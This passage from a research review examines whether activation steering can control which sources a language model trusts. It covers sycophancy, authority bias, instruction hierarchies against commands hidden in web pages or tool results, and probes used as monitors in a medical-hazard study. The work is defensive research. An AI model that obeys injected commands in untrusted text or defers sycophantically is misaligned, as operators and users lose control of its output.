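Reusing a direction that reduces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may not protect a model from other misleading sources. *Authority Bias in Language Models* reports that, in the models where it compares the two, an endorsement from a verified source caused more errors than one from the user. A developer who has tested an edit only for sycophancy shouldn't expect it to protect the model from an official-looking document.

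Even a direction fitted to authority itself may not help. In Gemma-4, the paper's authority direction tracks whether an endorsement is present but doesn't reliably control whether the model follows it. Shih and colleagues found the same gap between tracking and control with states and countries.

Mammen and colleagues report more success. Steering a model away from the bias improved its performance even when the endorsing expert was wrong. But an edit that always reduces deference would probably also make the model ignore some experts who are right. Tests of this method for safety therefore need to include both correct and incorrect endorsements, with results reported separately for each.

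### Trusted instructions and untrusted text

Conflicts between instructions are easier to handle in one respect, because the rule for which source to trust doesn't depend on who is right. The operator, meaning the person or company that sets the model's task, outranks a web page or a tool result regardless of their content. The software that builds the prompt already has the source of each token, so an attention edit could use those token positions directly, without having to infer a source's rank from its content.

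The model still has to read untrusted text for some tasks, such as summarizing a web page, and an edit that blocks attention to the page would make that task impossible. The model should use the page's facts but ignore any commands in it, and both arrive through the same tokens, so an attention edit as strong as Pan and colleagues' would be unsuitable. A useful edit would have to act on whatever makes the model treat text as a command, and a direction for factual trust may not do this.

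*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* addresses this problem most directly. Its tests with random heads support its choice of heads, but they aren't evidence that the method works against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it, or in long sessions where an assistant reads dozens of tool results.

The main alternative to steering is to train the model on conflicting instructions and reward it for obeying the higher-ranked one. A developer can also mark each token's rank in its starting vector and train the model to use the mark. Training can teach the model to treat the same sentence as a command in one position and as quoted material in another. Unlike steering, it doesn't depend on a single layer, direction and strength. But it needs more data, can damage the model's other abilities and is harder to undo.

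The comparisons between training and steering in the papers above concern passages rather than instructions, so they are only a rough guide. In Anand and colleagues' tests, the trained alternative was ContextDPO, which uses 13,500 examples to teach a model to prefer answers that agree with the passage. These are the percentages of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that followed the passage:

| Questions | ContextDPO | ContextFocus | ContextDPO with prompt | ContextFocus with prompt |
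|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 58 | 71 | 81 | 78 |
| Multi-step, one false fact | 58 | 54 | 60 | 49 |
| Multi-step, several false facts | 46 | 53 | 59 | 49 |

Steering does better than training on two of the three kinds of question without the special prompt, but training does better on all three when the prompt is added. The best result for each kind of question comes from a trained model with a good prompt, so steering looks more like a lower-compute substitute for training than an improvement on it.

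Training can also generalize badly. When Li, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on their conflict examples, its MMLU score fell by 5.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the gate. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning slightly improved results on familiar datasets but lowered the score on ConFiQA's single-step questions from 27 to 13. A trained defence therefore needs the same tests on unseen inputs as a steering edit does.

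A fair comparison of ways to control which instructions a model follows would test a plain prompt, steering, training and their combinations on the same model. It would measure how often the model obeys text it should treat as data, and how often it fails at ordinary tasks that require reading such text. The testers should also write the hostile inputs after the developers have finalised each defence.

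### Reading the answer without being able to correct it

The most direct challenge to steering as a safety tool is a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether researchers could correct a model that misses urgent cases. It used 400 short cases, half written by a physician and half real patient messages. Of these, 144 contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the other 256 are harmless. The task involves no source conflict, but like source control, it depends on whether information inside a model can be made to guide its answer.

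Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. The researchers then tried four editing methods, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model built around medical concepts that people can adjust. The table shows how many missed hazards each edit corrected and how many correct detections it lost.

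| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
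| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best edit corrected 24% of the missed hazards and lost 6% of the correct detections. This is a real gain that random directions didn't produce at the strengths tested, but most of the errors remain. The researchers built the edit's vector from the same cases they tested it on, which should have made the task easier. The table covers only real hazards, so it doesn't show whether the edit made the model treat more harmless messages as urgent.

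Several details make the contrast between knowing and acting less sharp than the paper claims. The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting 45% from 98%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 45% is the share of hazards the model flagged. The 98% measures how well pairs of cases are ranked, which doesn't depend on where one draws the line between urgent and harmless.

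The probe's task may also have been easier than it looks. Of the 144 hazards, 132 come from the physician-written half of the data, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases are real patient messages. A probe that recognized only which half a case came from would rank 83% of hazard-harmless pairs correctly, counting ties as half. The actual probe did much better, so it detected more than the text's origin, but this imbalance probably contributed to its near-perfect score.

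The scoring of the answers matters even more. A program looked for keywords to decide whether the model had flagged a hazard, and it missed many answers that recommended urgent action in the third person. A better version of the program raised the measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about half of the supposed misses were adequate answers that the first version didn't recognize. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because the same program scored the steered answers. But they built the steering directions from the contrast between detected and missed cases, so the labelling errors may have made those directions partly reflect wording.

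The four methods are also less varied than their number suggests. The directions at layers 22 and 23 come from the same kind of average difference, added at the last token of neighbouring layers. The sparse-feature result is odd because no answer changed category under any condition, including random features and doubled strength. The paper attributes this to later layers compensating for the edit, but an edit that never reached the model would produce the same result. The autoencoder was also poor, with about 1,455 features active at once.

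The study is therefore good evidence that a strong probe score doesn't guarantee a useful steering edit, but weaker evidence for a fundamental limit. On easier conflicts, SPARK's gate, which scales MLP blocks at every layer and learns from the model's answers, corrected some errors without causing others elsewhere. This suggests that learned edits across many layers can do better than a single averaged vector.

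Basu and colleagues also propose using the probe to send suspicious cases to a person, without changing the model. This is a much easier task for interpretability, because a monitor has to detect a problem but not repair it. A similar monitor could detect when a retrieved guideline conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, and the system could then show both to the user instead of silently choosing one. Such a monitor would need testing under realistic conditions, since the 200 real patient messages in Basu and colleagues' study contained only 12 hazards.

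### Cost, reversibility and model size

Steering remains attractive because it takes little data and computation to try. ContextFocus needs about a ninth as many examples as ContextDPO and doesn't slow down generation, whereas a method that compares several predictions raised the average decoding time of Llama-3.1-8B from 1.9 to 5.0 seconds. An operator can also switch off a steering edit immediately if it starts to cause errors. Even an edit too unreliable for deployment can help diagnose a failure. If changing a few heads restores the operator's answer, the model had access to the right information but gave it too little weight.

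Steering protects a model against bad documents, but because it is reversible, anyone who controls the model's software, including a bad operator, can remove the edit or reverse its sign.

There is little evidence from large models. Most of the experiments above use models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* goes up to 20 billion. Only ContextFocus and an older attention method worked at 70 billion. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the older method, which has a model pick out the key parts of its context and then directs more attention to them. It improved Llama3-70B-Instruct's question answering by 7.95% on average. The method helps a model use its context but, like ContextFocus, doesn't check whether the context is true.

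None of these papers reports steering the choice of source in a deployed commercial assistant, although closed models also put too much trust in whichever evidence comes first. The companies that run those models can access the activations, so they could test these edits at full scale and against the attacks their products receive.
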